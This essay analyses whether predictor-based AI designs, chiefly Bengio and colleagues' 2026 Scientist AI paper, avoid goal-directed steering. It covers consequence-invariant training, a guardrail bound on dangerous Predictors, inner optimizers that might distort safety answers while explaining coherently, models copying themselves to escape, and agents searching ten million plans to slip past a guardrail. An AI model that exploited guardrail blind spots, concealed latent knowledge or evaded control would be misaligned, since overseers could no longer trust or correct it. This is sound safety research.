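Suppose publishing a certain proof would let thieves break a bank's encryption. The proof has the same number of faulty steps whether or not the bank uses that encryption, so a search for a correct proof would treat it the same in both cases. The search could be extremely powerful and its result very harmful, but the system wouldn't have chosen the proof for its effect on the bank.

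Predicted cost is different. Suppose a delivery robot minimises

cost = minutes taken + 100 × predicted chance of hitting someone

The route through a market takes 5 minutes with a 20% chance of a collision, for a total of 25. The route around the market takes 12 minutes with a 1% chance, for a total of 13, so the robot goes around. If roadworks add 20 minutes to the longer route, its total rises to 33 and the robot drives through the market, because the delay outweighs the unchanged guardrail term. The robot still delivers the parcel when circumstances change, which is outcome-steering.

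Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would keep the robot out of the market, since the market route would then cost 205 and the alternative 42. But if the robot's world model fails to recognise people at dusk and predicts no chance of a collision, the market route costs 5 however large the penalty is. A search for the lowest cost therefore favours actions whose dangers the model has missed.

A planning energy can combine both kinds of term. Dai and Du sum three terms: how well the predicted states follow from the actions, how usual the actions are, and how much reward the plan earns. They warn that when events depend on chance, minimising this sum over whole plans also favours lucky events. Winning a lottery at odds of one in a million adds 13.8 to the energy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability. If the prize lowers the energy by 20, a plan to buy a ticket and win has a lower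 energy than a plan to stay at home, other things being equal. Planners can avoid this by choosing only the actions and leaving the odds as they are.

Whether minimising E amounts to steering depends on what E measures, not just on whether y is an action or an answer. Dai and Du describe robots that act by minimising an energy fitted to an expert's recorded actions. Here y is an action, but E measures how well it matches what the expert did, so any steering comes from imitating the expert. If y is instead an answer and E predicts whether the reader will buy something, minimising E steers the reader.

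The same distinction applies to checking. A program that evaluates a plan somebody else wrote can only accept or reject it. If another program searches for a plan by minimising the same energy, the checker becomes part of a planner. Kona seems to do some of both. Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* says that Kona can find the faulty step in a partial argument and also generates complete reasoning traces. The post says that low energy means "more consistent with constraints / objectives". A rule that limits how far a valve may open is a constraint on the plan itself, while an objective such as higher output from the plant is a result in the world.

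### Reading the objective

The best argument for LeCun's design is that people can inspect an explicit objective, and can edit it more easily than an aim spread through a language model's weights. Engineers can read the robot's cost function, see that a long enough delay outweighs a collision, and correct it before anyone is hurt. Dai and Du also stress that engineers can add or remove terms without retraining the rest.

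This works for terms that people know how to write. Harm to people is harder to measure than minutes, so a realistic cost would probably include learned parts. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that following LeCun's outline for the built-in cost would probably produce a machine motivated to escape human control, including by deceit. According to the post, it is an open problem to write any built-in cost that gives strong reason to expect a machine that is both controllable and capable of human-level research.

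A learned energy is much harder to interpret than one written by hand. Training an Energy-Based Transformer constrains where the descent ends, and many different energies lead to the same endpoint. Doubling E and halving the step size, for example, leaves every draft unchanged, so an energy of 3 has no fixed meaning. Low energy also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Chen and colleagues found that descent can settle on a wrong one, and their sudoku model's accuracy fell to 45.3% without a training term that discouraged this.

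An ordinary language model also assigns a number to any text, its probability, and nobody reads that as a statement of what the model is for. Researchers can test either kind of model by changing a prompt so that an answer would have different effects but be equally accurate, then checking whether the number changes. If it does, the model may be scoring more than fit. If it doesn't, the model may still respond to effects in untested situations.

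## Training that never rewards a prediction for its effects

Testers can change a prompt to see whether a model's answers respond to their effects, but this covers only the cases they think to try. A more general defence of predictors is based on how they are trained. If training never rewards a prediction for its effects, it does not push the network to favour one outcome in the world over another.

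### Credit for one word at a time

In the *FAQ*, porby distinguishes a network that has the goal of predicting well from one that simply predicts well. A network with that goal would sometimes make a worse prediction now to make later ones easier. A language model could do this only by shifting its probabilities towards words that lead to predictable text.

Suppose a phone keyboard learns from stored messages to predict the next word. After "I'm", 60% of the messages continue with "well" and 40% with "fine". The word after "fine" is always "thanks", but the keyboard predicts the word after "well" correctly only half the time. If it raised its probability for "fine" to 90% because "thanks" is easy to predict, its average loss on the word after "I'm" would rise from 0.67 to 1.42. Its loss on later words would not fall, because the stored messages are fixed and 60% of them would still continue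 with "well".

porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that gives points for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. Suppose the keyboard now earns a point for each correct guess in live conversations, where people often accept its suggestions. They accept "well" 90% of the time and "fine" 80% of the time, and otherwise type the other word.

| Suggestion | First guess right | Second guess right | Average points |
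|---|---|---|---|
| "well" | 0.90 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55 | 1.45 |
| "fine" | 0.80 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 1.70 |

The keyboard now does better by suggesting "fine", although that guess is wrong more often. It has learned to make people easier to predict.

Next-token training can still favour pre-caching, since that prepares activations for later words without biasing the output.

The argument shows that training doesn't favour this kind of bias, but not that the bias is absent. A small bias barely raises the loss. For example, raising the probability of "fine" from 40% to 41% adds only 0.0002. A bias that appears only in situations missing from the training data doesn't raise the training loss at all. porby accepts that a network needn't learn values that match its loss function, and argues only that a loss on every word constrains it far more than a distant reward does. porby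 also says that small experiments can't prove that future language models will be goal-agnostic, though evidence against it would call for a large change in belief.

### A predictor that explains what people say

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns the same idea into a design. The system's Predictor, Q, takes a statement y and a context x, and returns a probability that y is true. Its target is the posterior

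Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is a prior that favours simple explanations and Dₙ is a fixed dataset. The training objective has to be zero when Q matches this posterior on every question, and positive otherwise.

The dataset separates what people say from what is true. An ordinary language model that reads a mattress promoter's posts learns to write like a promoter. The Scientist AI pipeline would instead record that a certain user claimed, on a certain site and date, that the mattress relieves back pain. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts.

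Whenever a communication act makes a claim, the system must also consider whether the claim is true. Suppose there is at first a 50% chance that a mattress relieves back pain. There is a 90% chance that a promoter would say it works, whether or not it does. For an ordinary customer, the chance is 40% if it works and 5% if it doesn't. A promoter's claim therefore leaves the probability that the mattress works at 50%, while an ordinary customer's claim raises it to 89%. A model that merely continued the promoter's post would praise the mattress 90% of the time.

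A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help explain the data, such as "the author works for the company". The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system can average its answer over them. If the author has a 24% chance of being a promoter, the chance that the mattress works is

0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 89% = 80%

This is a promising way to learn about people's aims without adopting them. But Bengio and colleagues list only requirements for sorting the data, not a finished algorithm. It is also unclear how well the distinction would hold in subjects such as psychology and politics, where nearly all the data are things people have said. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the distinction because one fact can explain many people's statements, and they propose testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

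### What statelessness contributes

The Predictor is also stateless. Bengio and colleagues count this as a further mitigation, but their argument depends little on it. They worry mainly about a Predictor that underestimates harm on many related questions, and a fixed function can do that without memory. The program around the Predictor may also include earlier questions in the context. The algebra of their main theorem would work just as well for a system with memory.

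### Training that ignores consequences

The more important requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers cause, or for what anyone expects or wants them to cause.

This requirement excludes more than reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from ten versions of a Predictor and keeps the version whose forecasts come true most often. A version whose warnings of bank runs help cause them would have an advantage, so the requirement forbids this method. The developer may still train a Predictor to forecast what a warning would do, and may add records of any bank runs to the data for later training.

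Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such rearrangement,

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

They illustrate this with a number z that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that z will move up, that becomes the real chance. Every forecast in this range is correct, so the Predictor can steer z by choosing which one to announce. The table shows what it would announce if it were steering z towards 5 or 0.

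| Current value of z | Chance of moving up, steering towards 5 | Chance of moving up, steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

Swapping up and down also swaps 3 and −3, so the two forecasts in a column must add up to 100%. This rules out steering towards 5 but allows steering towards 0. In a second version, z moves around a ring from a random starting point, and an invariant Predictor can't favour any position.

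Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the exception at zero. They also acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that the protection depends on how many suitable rearrangements the real world allows. They don't analyse this. Few real events have a counterpart as exact as a mirror image. For example, it is hard to say what could be swapped with a bank failure while leaving the past and the prior unchanged.

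The exact posterior is provably consequence-invariant, but an imperfect Predictor almost certainly isn't, because its errors will be lopsided. The invariance requirement therefore applies to the training process, and a separate argument addresses the errors that remain.

### The main bound

The separate argument assumes that a program called a guardrail screens the Predictor's answers. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is too large.

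A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail in place, it raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit compared with never answering. With a limit of 0.69, for example, a dangerous Predictor more than doubles the odds of the harm.

Now group all possible Predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks' weights are still random. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. At every step of training,

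probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share during training is at most C_bad times the original share, and the original share is at most R_shell. The average over all the bands is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell.

How much protection the theorem gives depends entirely on the sizes of the two factors. If R_shell is one in a billion and training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times as common within a band, the probability is at most one in a million. If training can make them a billion times as common, the bound is one and the theorem gives no protection.

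### Are dangerous errors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

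They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figures only illustrate the scale. But R_shell depends heavily on independence. If one Predictor in 1,000 fails to recognise a certain kind of manipulation, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and R_shell would be at least one in 1,000.

An even simpler error could have this effect. The guardrail compares the predicted harm with and without a release. A network that ignores whether there is a release predicts the same harm in both cases, so every answer passes. This error doesn't require an elaborate coincidence, though whether it is dangerous depends on the answers. Such a network might have a high loss, but R_shell takes the worst band, including high-loss bands.

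An appendix estimates the dangerous share in each band more precisely:

dangerous share ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − d · Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of independent ways Predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as d grows. N is the number of harmful patterns, and K₀ allows for an uneven starting distribution. K measures how well the features that guide training, such as gradients, happen to pick out dangerous Predictors. If d · Ψ is 100 and the other terms add up to 35, the share is at most e⁻⁶⁵, or about 6 in 10²⁹. If K is 65 higher, the bound rises to one.

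Bengio and colleagues expect d to be astronomically large and K to stay small by comparison. They also warn that Ψ could collapse if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

### An optimizer inside the Predictor

Training might also produce an inner optimizer with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because an inner optimizer would still have to make a rare pattern of errors that consequence-invariant training doesn't reward.

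This reply doesn't show that C_bad is small, because training could favour dangerous Predictors for some other reason. Suppose that one network in a trillion starts out with a powerful general-purpose search, and that training raises this to one in ten because search improves predictions. Suppose also that only these networks can be dangerous, and that a fixed fraction of them are. Training then makes dangerous networks 100 billion times as common, even though it never rewarded a prediction for its effects.

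The result could still be safe. If one in 100,000 of these networks is dangerous, the final probability is one in a million, and if one in ten is dangerous, the final probability is one in a hundred. We can't infer which figure is closer to the truth from the absence of a reward for effects. porby's doubts about whether training would produce a hidden strategist are more directly relevant.

Bengio and colleagues have a fallback argument that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough training, the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, which has no errors to coordinate. But this argument doesn't cover the imperfect Predictors that come earlier in training, and it requires the posterior itself to be safe behind the guardrail.

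That second condition can fail even if the guardrail checks every answer. Suppose it permits answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and these increases add up. After 1,000 answers the total is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The guardrail would need a limit on the total increase across the whole series, and Bengio and colleagues leave designing one to future work.

### Predictions that make themselves true

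A predictor that never received a reward for its effects can still affect what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%. If the forecast is 30% or more, depositors withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be correct. In general, a self-consistent forecast q satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

Sometimes no forecast is accurate once people react to it. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, which lowers the real chance to 10%. When the published chance is below 50%, they take the road and the real chance is 80%. The most accurate forecast is just under 50%, which is still about 30 percentage points too low.

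Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating publication as an intervention, as Ortega and colleagues did with a model's own actions. The Predictor estimates what would happen for each possible forecast, so its target is still a single posterior. The scaffold then chooses which forecast to publish, using criteria that people can read and audit. If several forecasts are consistent, it might choose the one with the lowest predicted harm, and if none are, it can choose the one with the smallest error.

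In the bank example, the scaffold that publishes 5% keeps the bank open, so the whole system steers the outcome even though the Predictor has no preference. Putting this choice in readable code is an improvement, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes the code should favour.

An ordinary language model has no separate scaffold to make that choice. In the FAQ, porby accepts that a model's predictions about its own predictions leave some freedom in principle, but expects the context to narrow it. Eight runs of one such prompt on ChatGPT-4 produced "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each. After a subtle change to the prompt, the model guessed correctly every time. The context clearly matters, but five different answers in eight runs suggest that it can still leave a lot of freedom.

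### Knowledge that the Predictor doesn't report

A network might internally represent a danger that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues think the Explainer would help because it expresses the reasons for an answer as statements that the Predictor must evaluate. If the Predictor gave a high probability to "this code copies the model to another server" and a low one to "this code helps the model escape", training would penalise the inconsistency.

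This works only for knowledge that the network can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other representations could remain hidden, and that an inner optimizer might give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. For those cases they rely on the argument that dangerous patterns of error are rare. R_shell and C_bad therefore still need to be small, even with the Explainer.

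### What the paper establishes

The parts of the argument have very different support.

| Part of the argument | Status in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given C_bad |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Informal argument |
| A trained network approaches the posterior | Assumption |
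| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumption |
| Software can separate claims from facts | Requirement without a finished algorithm |
| A complete system works as intended | No test |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, calls the paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The safety theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by what will actually happen, so a Predictor that recommends a poisonous chemical can count as safe if the data contain no sign that it is poisonous. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

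Bengio made a stronger claim in an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out. He said the chance of the system achieving a difficult and harmful goal would be exponentially small, and that adding noise during training would help guarantee this. The paper, however, says the effect of noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study. Bengio also said in the interview that he expected the first version to be "scrappy" and that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it.

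### From classifier to chess player

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* contrasts an ordinary classifier with a chess engine, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. But a classifier that sorts chess moves by quality becomes a chess engine when a program plays the moves it rates highest. Ruoss and colleagues' chess program works almost exactly this way.

It still matters whether the classifier itself only predicts the quality of moves or has the goal of winning. If the program started playing the lowest-rated move, a classifier that only predicts would keep the same ratings, and the program would lose. A network that had the goal of winning, and had information about the change, would reverse its ratings. Consequence-invariant training is meant to produce a network that only predicts.

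A predictor without goals can still be part of an unsafe system, because the scaffold around it can supply goals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that one could ask an honest predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal, then use the answers to choose actions. LawZero plans to build an agent this way, with a guardrail that also predicts harm.

Choosing actions this way can exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If it misses one harmful plan in a million, a search through ten million harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Bengio recognises that a separately trained agent could find such loopholes. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail as one network, and rejecting plans when the guardrail is unsure. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

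*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* concludes that keeping goals out of the whole system is a matter of governance, because no theorem about a predictor's training can establish that nobody will add a scaffold.

People who accept the distinction can also disagree about how much it matters for safety. Training a system to raise a company's share price over several years seems more likely to produce a dangerous agent than training it to label fixed data. But if training that doesn't reward outcomes needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra might bring back some of the danger.

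### Whether the assumptions restate the conclusion

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also criticises an earlier theorem by Bengio and others (2025), which bounds the probability of harm using the most pessimistic of several plausible theories. The theorem holds only if the true theory is among the hypotheses and starts with a nonzero probability. The paper argues that checking this condition for an AI system in the open world would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what a safety guarantee was supposed to provide.

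Bengio and colleagues also assume in their 2026 paper that at least one of their hypotheses is correct. They defend this by allowing hypotheses in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. That makes the assumption more plausible for the ideal posterior, but a real network can only approximate that posterior.

A similar objection applies to C_bad. We can know that it is small only if we know that training doesn't make dangerous Predictors much more common, which is close to what the theorem is supposed to show. The theorem is still useful because it separates how common dangerous Predictors are at the start from what training does to them, and researchers can investigate each question.

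Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence in its favor. If one network in a billion were dangerous, a search of a million random networks would still find none 99.9% of the time, almost as often as if no networks were dangerous.
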